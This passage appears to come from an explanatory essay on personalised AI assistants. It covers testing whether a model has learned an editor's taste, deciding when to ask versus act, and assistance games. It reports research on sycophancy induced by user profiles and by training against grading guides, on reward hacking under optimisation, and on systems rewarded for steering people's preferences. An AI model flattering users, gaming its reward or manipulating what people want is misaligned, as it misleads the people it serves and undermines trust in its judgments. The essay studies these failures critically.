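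On the pairs where the editor disagrees with the majority, the personal model is right 39% of the time and the general model is never right. A fair comparison is with a model that contradicts the majority at random. The personal model contradicts the majority on 48 pairs. The editor disagrees with the majority on 38% of all pairs, so 48 random contradictions would be right about 18 times. The personal model is right 30 times, which is very unlikely to be luck (z of about 4). So it has learned something about when she disagrees with other editors, though 200 pairs are too few to establish that it is more accurate overall than the general model.

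The model may still not have learned her own taste. Some pairs divide editors almost evenly, and anyone is more likely to depart from the majority on those. A model that recognises such pairs could do better than contradicting the majority at random without having learned anything about her. Repeating the calculation with a colleague's choices in place of hers would help to rule this out. Some of her 76 departures will be slips, so it also helps to use only pairs on which she has given the same answer twice.

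### Average answers with a low error

As with the survey twins, predictions close to the average can look accurate. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 125 Facebook users with at least 25 posts each. A model read each user's posts and answered a 60-question personality questionnaire as that user. The researchers then compared the model's trait scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the user's real ones.

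For openness to experience, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 with people's posts and 0.58 without them. Two much smaller models reached 0.47 without any posts, so GPT-4's result is not a clear success. Its error was lower than the 0.68 from drawing scores at random from a large population's distribution, but that is a weak baseline. If scores follow a bell curve, a random draw has about 41% more error than predicting the average for everyone.

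The errors were also very uneven. GPT-4 was off by about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest openness, but by about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. It mostly gave answers typical of an open person, and most of these users were fairly open. PersonaMem-v2 showed the same weakness when users' preferences went against a stereotype.

Missing evidence was only part of the problem. Even when Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models a user's true trait scores, most failed to answer consistently like someone with those scores, though GPT-4 did fairly well for extraversion and neuroticism. The study covers only GPT-4 and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so current models may do better. The check still applies to any model. If the assistant makes nearly the same predictions for ten editors whose real choices vary widely, it is predicting the average editor.

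### Useful options that disappear

A personalised assistant can also fail by leaving out useful suggestions. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice. They pooled the suggestions from all the answers to each request and had a language model mark which ones would be useful to each user. They measured how many of those useful suggestions a model's answers included.

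Across 13 models, answers written without personal information included an average of 81% of the useful suggestions. That share fell to 44% when the models had a user profile, and to 40% when they also had records of past conversations. For GPT-5.4, a profile alone lowered the share from 87% to 34%. Asking models to first consider whether the personal information was necessary helped only a little.

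Leaving out useful suggestions isn't always a fault. A person may prefer three good ideas to a complete list, and Wang and colleagues accept that less variety is sometimes desirable. The pattern of omissions is more worrying. On a question about extra income, the answers favoured online surveys and small digital tasks for young users and crafts for women, and they suggested consulting less often to users in poor physical health. This analysis covers only one question, and with 42 options tested for each characteristic, about two would appear significant by chance. Still, an assistant that knows the editor used to be a court reporter might discard lyrical openings because it associates court reporters with plain prose.

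A person who sees only the openings an assistant accepts would have trouble noticing that it rejects others she would like. Suppose the assistant shows her 10 of 100 openings and she likes 9 of them. If she would also have liked 9 of the 90 it rejected, she approves of 90% of what she sees but misses half of what she would have liked. To check for this, someone can mix 30 randomly chosen rejects with the accepted openings and have her judge them all without labels. On average, she would like three of the 30 rejects, and the chance that she would like none is only about 2%.

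### Agreement that looks like knowledge

An assistant that agrees with the editor may seem to understand her. Suppose her profile lists a dislike of scenes, and the assistant tells her that opening A is weak because it is a scene. She agrees, but the assistant has only repeated what she told it.

Models readily follow a stated preference. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in a user's profile, 94.8% of the models' evaluations reversed too. This is sensible for an assistant that predicts the user's choices, but it is a failure when the user asks for an independent opinion. In either case, it doesn't show whether the model has learned tastes the user has not stated. A better test uses pairs that the stated preference cannot decide. If the user has stated a preference between scenes and plain statements, for example, each pair could contain two scenes or two plain statements.

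Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the sources of sycophancy, which they define as agreement where the situation calls for correction or doubt. One possible source is training on human preferences, since people may reward models for agreeing with them. In three collections of human choices, people chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The difference was often largest where the user was right. Preference data therefore seem to be a weaker cause of sycophancy than many people have assumed.

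Personal information had a clearer effect. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised such agreement by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference.

A sycophantic assistant can pass a swap test. If the score is how much the editor likes the assistant's answers, her own profile may score higher than a colleague's because it helps the assistant flatter her. The swap test is informative only when the score comes from choices she made without the assistant.

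### Why optimising for predicted taste makes errors larger

An assistant may also use its model of her taste to write openings, by generating many drafts and keeping the one with the highest score. Small errors in the model then matter much more. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the problem by splitting the fitted score *r* into two parts:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

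Here *q* is how acceptable the output really is, *s* is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α is the weight on *q*. Suppose α is one half, and *q* and *s* vary independently and by the same amount. A draft chosen at random is expected to be average on both. The best-scoring of 20 drafts is expected to be about 1.3 standard deviations above average on both, and the best of 1,000 about 2.3. Selecting for a high score therefore increases the spurious feature as much as it improves the draft.

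A spurious feature can begin to do harm when an assistant optimises for it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that optimisation can lead to outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data, where the fitted score is untested. An assistant might infer from the editor's fifty choices that the sooner an opening reaches its finding, the better, but none of those openings put the finding in the first six words. If the assistant pushes the rule that far, it will produce the version she liked less than either A or B.

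In a 2023 experiment, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained another model to score well on an imperfect copy of it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the true score, given by the fixed model, rose at first and then declined as optimisation continued. New faults can keep appearing during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists faults in creative writing that its system began to penalise as training went on. At step 10 it added a penalty for dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself, and at step 85 it added one for stories that turn a whole society into a metaphor for a single emotional lesson.

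Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how one such error grew. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an automated judge reward agreement. For each value, they had Claude Opus write one grading guide that emphasised it and one that emphasised its opposite. The guide that emphasised supportiveness rewarded answers that validate the user's views. They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B to score well under each guide.

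| Training steps | Extra unwarranted agreement under the emphasised guides |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

The guides stayed the same throughout, so the error grew because of longer training against them. The effect is modest, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had selected the values to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The researchers also didn't measure whether people liked the answers less overall, so the experiment shows that an error grew but doesn't show that true quality declined.

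A good score on held-out pairs does not guarantee good drafts. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared reward models' rankings on two existing tests of personal preference with how well the models worked for selecting outputs or training models. The rank correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. The correlations for the benchmark's own test were higher, at 0.26 and 0.37, but still weak. If the assistant will select from twenty drafts, the test should mix the drafts it selects with drafts picked at random.

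### Why approval afterwards is weak evidence

The easiest check is to show the editor the assistant's recommendation and ask whether she agrees. Suppose she has a firm preference on 64% of pairs and follows the recommendation on the rest. An assistant that recommends at random will match half of her firm preferences, or 32% of all pairs, and she will accept its choice on the other 36%. She will therefore agree with it 68% of the time, the same as the personal model's score in the blind test.

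This can happen even if she is sincere and careful. A recommendation can draw her attention to an opening's strengths, and the experiments on choice blindness suggest that she could then give convincing reasons for a choice that was not originally hers. Her approval also can't reflect what she never saw. In Wang and colleagues' study, personal information halved the share of useful suggestions, but annotators' average rating of usefulness fell only from 4.6 to 4.3 out of 5.

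Recording her choice before showing the recommendation avoids most of the problem. When that is impractical, the assistant can recommend an opening at random for a small share of pairs where a poor choice would do no harm. If she accepts 80% of its real recommendations and 68% of the random ones, only the 12-point difference is evidence that it can predict her taste. Even blind choices may drift towards the assistant's style, so she should occasionally rejudge pairs she first judged before she began using it, to see whether her answers have moved towards what it usually recommends.

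## Deciding when the model should ask and when the person should decide

An assistant that predicts 68% of the editor's choices will be much surer about some pairs than others. For each new article, it can choose an opening itself, ask her a question first, show her several openings, or leave the decision to her. The best option depends on how sure the assistant is, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much of her time preventing one would take.

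### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that she would run B. A right guess is worth 10 and a wrong one costs 20, compared with 0 for leaving the space blank. Acting on the guess is then worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If interrupting her costs 2 and her answer is always right, asking is worth 10 − 2, or 8, so the assistant should ask.

More generally, let *p* be the chance that the guess is right, G the gain from a right guess, L the loss from a wrong one and *c* the cost of asking. Acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L and asking is worth G − c, so asking is better when

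c < (1 − p)(G + L)

The right-hand side is the chance of an error multiplied by the missed gain plus the loss that the error would cause. Here it is 0.2 × 30 = 6, so a question is worth asking if its burden on her is less than 6.

The rule compares asking only with acting. With these values, acting beats leaving the space blank only when the assistant is more than two thirds sure. Acting is worth 0.4 at 68% confidence and −2 at 60%, so at 60% the assistant should compare asking with leaving the space blank. A reliable answer is then worth up to 10, rather than the 12 the formula gives by comparing asking with acting.

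The assistant's confidence also has to match its accuracy. If it estimates a 95% chance of being right but is right only 80% of the time, it will calculate that a question is worth at most 1.5 and won't ask when asking subtracts 2. It then gets 4 on average, when it could have gotten 8 by asking. Held-out judgments can reveal this error, because the assistant should be right on about 95% of the pairs to which it assigns 95% confidence.

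### When her answer may be wrong

If her answers are right only with probability *r*, and the assistant follows them, the rule becomes

c < (r − p)(G + L)

| Reliability of her answer | Value of asking at a cost of 2 | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 6 |
| 95% | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 5 | 3 |
| 85% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 2 | 0 |

Acting is worth 4, so a question that reduces the payoff by 2 is worth asking only if her answer is at least about 87% reliable. At 80%, her answer is no more reliable than the assistant's guess, so the assistant would have no reason to switch if she contradicted it. The question would interrupt her without changing what the assistant does.

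An answer like "whatever you think" does much less harm than a wrong one, because the assistant can recognise it and fall back on its guess. Asking is worth 6.8 if she answers one question in five this way and the rest correctly, but only 2 if she gives a confident wrong answer one time in five.

### Offering options or handing over

The assistant can often get a more reliable answer by taking more of her time. It could ask whether she still prefers plain statements, show her both openings, or hand her the whole article and let her choose or write an opening herself. The times and reliabilities below are invented. Each option takes as long for the cover story as for an ordinary article, but the gain and loss are five times as large.

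| Policy | Cost to her | Chance of the right opening | Value, ordinary article | Value, cover story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best guess | 0 | 80% | 4 | 20 |
| Ask a general question | 1 | 85% | 4.5 | 26.5 |
| Show her both openings | 3 | 95% | 5.5 | 39.5 |
| Hand over the decision | 6 | 99% | 3.7 | 42.5 |

The assistant is equally unsure about the two pieces, but showing her both openings is best for the ordinary article, and leaving the decision to her is best for the cover story. If it were 95% sure about the ordinary article, it should act without asking, which would be worth 8.5.

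Options are also useful when the assistant can't list what the editor might want. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) propose that when a person's goals are hard to infer, a machine should increase the person's ability to control their surroundings. For the editor, that might mean keeping the surveyor's quotes and the flood figures at hand, so that she can quickly write an opening the assistant never thought of. But more options can waste her time, because she has to read them.

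Spangher and colleagues propose leaving some judgments to people, and the editor may want to keep some for herself even where the assistant is accurate. She might enjoy choosing the cover opening, or think that she will lose her judgment if she stops choosing. The time she spends choosing is then not simply lost, and only she can say how much making the choice is worth to her.

### Testing the rule with language models

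*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The model chooses questions much as in the information-gain method, but it values each one by how much the answer should improve its final decision, minus a penalty for asking. It stops when no question should improve the decision by more than the penalty. The researchers report that this method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives for each condition.

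One of their tests mixed low and high stakes. The model had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. The penalty per question was the same for both, but the model kept asking about diseases after a rule based on confidence alone would have stopped. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, Gemini's average score was 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative.

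The rule did worse when the penalty for each question was high. With a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38, while the best alternative scored 2.28. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. If the model's estimates were accurate, the rule should on average score at least as well as asking nothing, so the model probably overestimated the value of the answers. Its probabilities were indeed less accurate for diseases than for animals.

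The researchers also chose the penalty for asking a question, and they kept it the same however many questions the model had already asked. A real editor may not mind the first interruption of the day but be furious at the tenth. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the burden of a question is an open problem. An assistant could start by asking the editor how many questions a day she will accept, then save them for the decisions where asking would help most.

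### Assistance games

The calculations so far treat asking as a step that comes before acting. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same world, and the machine learns what the person wants as they go along. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game in which both players receive the same reward at each step:

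R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here *s* is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches what the person does. Because the robot and the person share the same reward, the robot benefits from learning what the person wants and the person benefits from teaching it, so nobody has to program learning or teaching as a separate goal.

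A person can sometimes get a better result by choosing what teaches the robot her preferences instead of what she would choose alone. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office supplies, then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers that she clearly prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.04 less, but the robot learns that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more.

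An editor who slightly prefers statements might likewise run a few scenes in the assistant's first month, so that it doesn't fill the magazine with statements. Her choices would be partly meant to teach the assistant, so a model that treated each one as her favourite would misinterpret them.

Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, argue that this arrangement has advantages over the usual one, in which a system first learns a reward model and then acts on it. A system that learns and acts under a single policy can plan around what it expects to learn later. If the editor is in a meeting until three, for example, the assistant can check the flood figures and lay out the rest of the page, which she will need whichever opening she prefers, and ask her about the opening at three. Until then, it can also avoid steps that would rule out one of the openings.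 A system that has to finish learning before it acts would have to wait for her answer before starting, or guess which opening she prefers.

Such games are hard to solve. Earlier work mostly used small grids with about ten goals or fewer, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a Minecraft building task. It did better there than assistants trained the way developers typically train language models. Applying it to language models themselves remains future work.

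### When acting is a way of asking

Acting also provides information when the person can correct the result. Suppose a wrong opening costs the editor 3 to correct, after which she has the one she wants. A wrong guess is then worth 7 instead of −20, and acting is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4

This is better than the 8 from asking first, but it depends on her noticing the assistant's mistakes. If she catches only half of them, acting is worth 6.7, and the assistant should ask first.

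*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into REVOIR, an assistant based on assistance games. A language model lists possible intentions, scores how well each fits the conversation, and predicts how the user would respond to a question or an attempt. In one test, simulated users asked ambiguous questions, and in one version they could correct the answer. With the largest allowance for words read and written, a small Llama model using REVOIR asked 5.6 clarifying questions per conversation when users couldn't make corrections. Allowing corrections reduced this to 2.6 questions, plus 1.3 corrections, with about the same accuracy. With the smallest allowance, questions also fell by about half, but the total of questions and corrections rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

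In a second test, REVOIR planned meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR's prompt included other users' preferences as examples. Without them it satisfied 49.5%, so more than half of its lead over the fine-tuned model came from those examples.

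More reasoning alone did not lead models to ask better questions. When GPT-5.4-mini decided whether to ask without REVOIR, it asked very few questions except at the lowest reasoning settings, and its answers did not improve consistently. The extra reasoning seems to have gone into answering rather than into deciding whether to ask. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better without asking, because it often covered several interpretations at once. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions. The scoring did not penalise length, so the result doesn't show that users would want such answers; an editor who asks for an opening, for example, may not want to read several.

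The simulated users were also stricter than people. Nine human annotators judged a sample of 89 conversations and agreed with only 8 of the simulated users' 18 rejections. Tests with such users may therefore exaggerate how often a first attempt needs correcting.

### When the model of the person is wrong

In an assistance game, the machine is unsure of the goal and shares the person's reward, which should give it an incentive to learn the goal and no reason to deceive. *AssistanceZero* presents the lack of a reason to deceive as an advantage over training on people's ratings. The main objection is that these benefits depend on how the machine connects what people do with what they want. Behaviour alone can't establish that connection, as the example of the anti-rational editor showed and as Rohin Shah granted on the podcast AXRP (2020). The machine therefore has to start with a model of how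 people act, and it may learn the wrong goal if that model is wrong.

*The assistive multi-armed bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studied people who are still finding out what they like, which is common in matters of taste. A simulated person repeatedly chose among options of unknown value while a robot tried to help. The help improved results for most of the ways the person might learn, but a robot that assumed the person already knew what they liked could leave them worse off than no help at all. If the editor tries three diary openings to see how they read, an assistant that makes this assumption will conclude that she likes diaries and stop showing her alternatives she hasn't tried.

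A wrong model does the most damage when the assistant is nearly certain. The assistant in the earlier example counted three versions of one answer as separate evidence and became 99.9% sure that the editor prefers statements. If she now picks a scene, and the assistant assumes that 10% of her choices are mistakes, it will still be 99.1% sure that she prefers statements and will treat her choice as a mistake. She would have to pick scenes four times in a row before the assistant concluded that she more likely prefers scenes.

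One reply is to use a better model of the person, such as one that allows for learning. This helped in Chan and colleagues' experiments, but someone has to know which feature of human behaviour is missing. Another is to have the machine check whether any of its explanations fits. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes robots that, after observing certain human actions, lose "situational confidence" and choose not to act. An assistant could likewise hand the decision back to the editor when all of its explanations fit the editor's recent choices badly.

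Some evidence also suggests that an imperfect model is good enough. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made simulated users dismiss 20% of questions with remarks such as "I don't remember exactly". REVOIR did not account for such replies, but its advantages mostly remained. However, these replies were obviously uninformative, and the test did not include users who answer confidently but wrongly, which is the more worrying case for tacit taste.

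None of these replies restores the guarantee, because the correct explanation may still be missing while a wrong one fits well. A simple safeguard is to let the editor's veto take effect whatever the assistant believes. The assistant will sometimes act on a veto she made by mistake, but she can reverse that more easily than she can argue with an assistant that is certain she is mistaken.

### Preferences that change

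Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the goal stays the same during the game, but the editor's preferences can change, so evidence about them goes out of date. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that she dislikes scenes at dawn, and there is a 1% chance each month that this preference reverses. After a year without new evidence, it should be only about 85% sure. The expected value of a reliable answer has then risen from 1.5 to 4.4, so a question with a burden of 2 is now worth asking.

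In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study repeated games between a person and an assistant in which the person's preferences can change between rounds. They give what they describe as the first provably efficient ways for both to learn to cooperate. The person knows their current preference in every round, and the assistant has to infer it from their actions. The results would therefore cover an editor who knows she no longer likes dawn scenes, but not one who hasn't noticed that her taste has changed.

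The harder case is when the assistant causes the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) extends the usual mathematics of decision-making so that a person's reward function can change and an AI system can influence it. The paper shows that existing training methods may reward a system for influencing people in questionable ways.

Suppose the editor now rates openings that make a statement 8 out of 10 and openings that set a scene 5. If the assistant shows her only scenes for a month, she will come to rate them 9. If it shows her only statements, she will keep rating them 8. An assistant trained to maximise her rating at the end of the month should therefore show her scenes, even though her original taste would rate them only 5.

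Judging the assistant by her original taste would remove this incentive, but it would also penalize the assistant for introducing her to diary openings that she came to love. Requiring the assistant's choices to suit both her earlier and her later taste would be safer, but the assistant could then do almost nothing that might change her mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment with such a person and find that each can either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

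Developers can avoid some of the problem by scoring each recommendation to the editor only on the decision it is for, not on what she will like next month. That removes the reward for deliberately changing her taste, but her taste may still drift towards whatever the assistant shows her. She can decide how much of this influence to accept. She might welcome one unfamiliar opening a week, provided that the assistant labels it as an experiment and doesn't choose it to make her easier to please.

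### Preferences or the standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a person's preferences are the wrong target for alignment. They think an AI system that serves someone in a particular role should follow the standards appropriate to that role, and a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. They point out that people who compare chatbot answers for a developer are mostly applying standards such as harmlessness, rather than reporting what they would want as users. A model can learn an approximation of those standards from their choices.

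This describes the editor's work fairly well. When she chooses B, she is judging what the magazine should print, which may differ from what she would read on holiday. If opening B gets the share of flooded houses wrong, a good assistant should tell her, even if it is sure she would run it. The standards of her role also help the assistant interpret her Friday choices, which her behaviour alone could not explain. If it knows that an editor should choose for the reader even when she is tired, it has a reason to ask her to look again on Monday.

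However, these standards are often not enough to choose between A and B. Two good editors can apply the same standards and disagree, so the assistant also needs evidence about the particular editor it is helping. The standards are also partly tacit, so a model has to learn much of them from editors' judgments, and noise and missing context make that difficult. Somebody also has to decide what the role requires. If the publisher thinks a good editor maximises page views and the editor disagrees, calling either view the standard of the role doesn't settle whether the assistant should serve the publisher or the editor.

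For taste, a workable compromise is for the assistant to follow the editor's preferences within the limits set by its role's standards. The assistant would refuse to invent a quotation for her, warn her about the wrong figure, and otherwise help her run the opening she likes. Tan Zhi-Xuan also worked on REVOIR, whose success in the kitchen is measured by how many of the user's preferences it satisfies. The two positions are compatible if satisfying preferences about milk is part of what a good kitchen assistant does.
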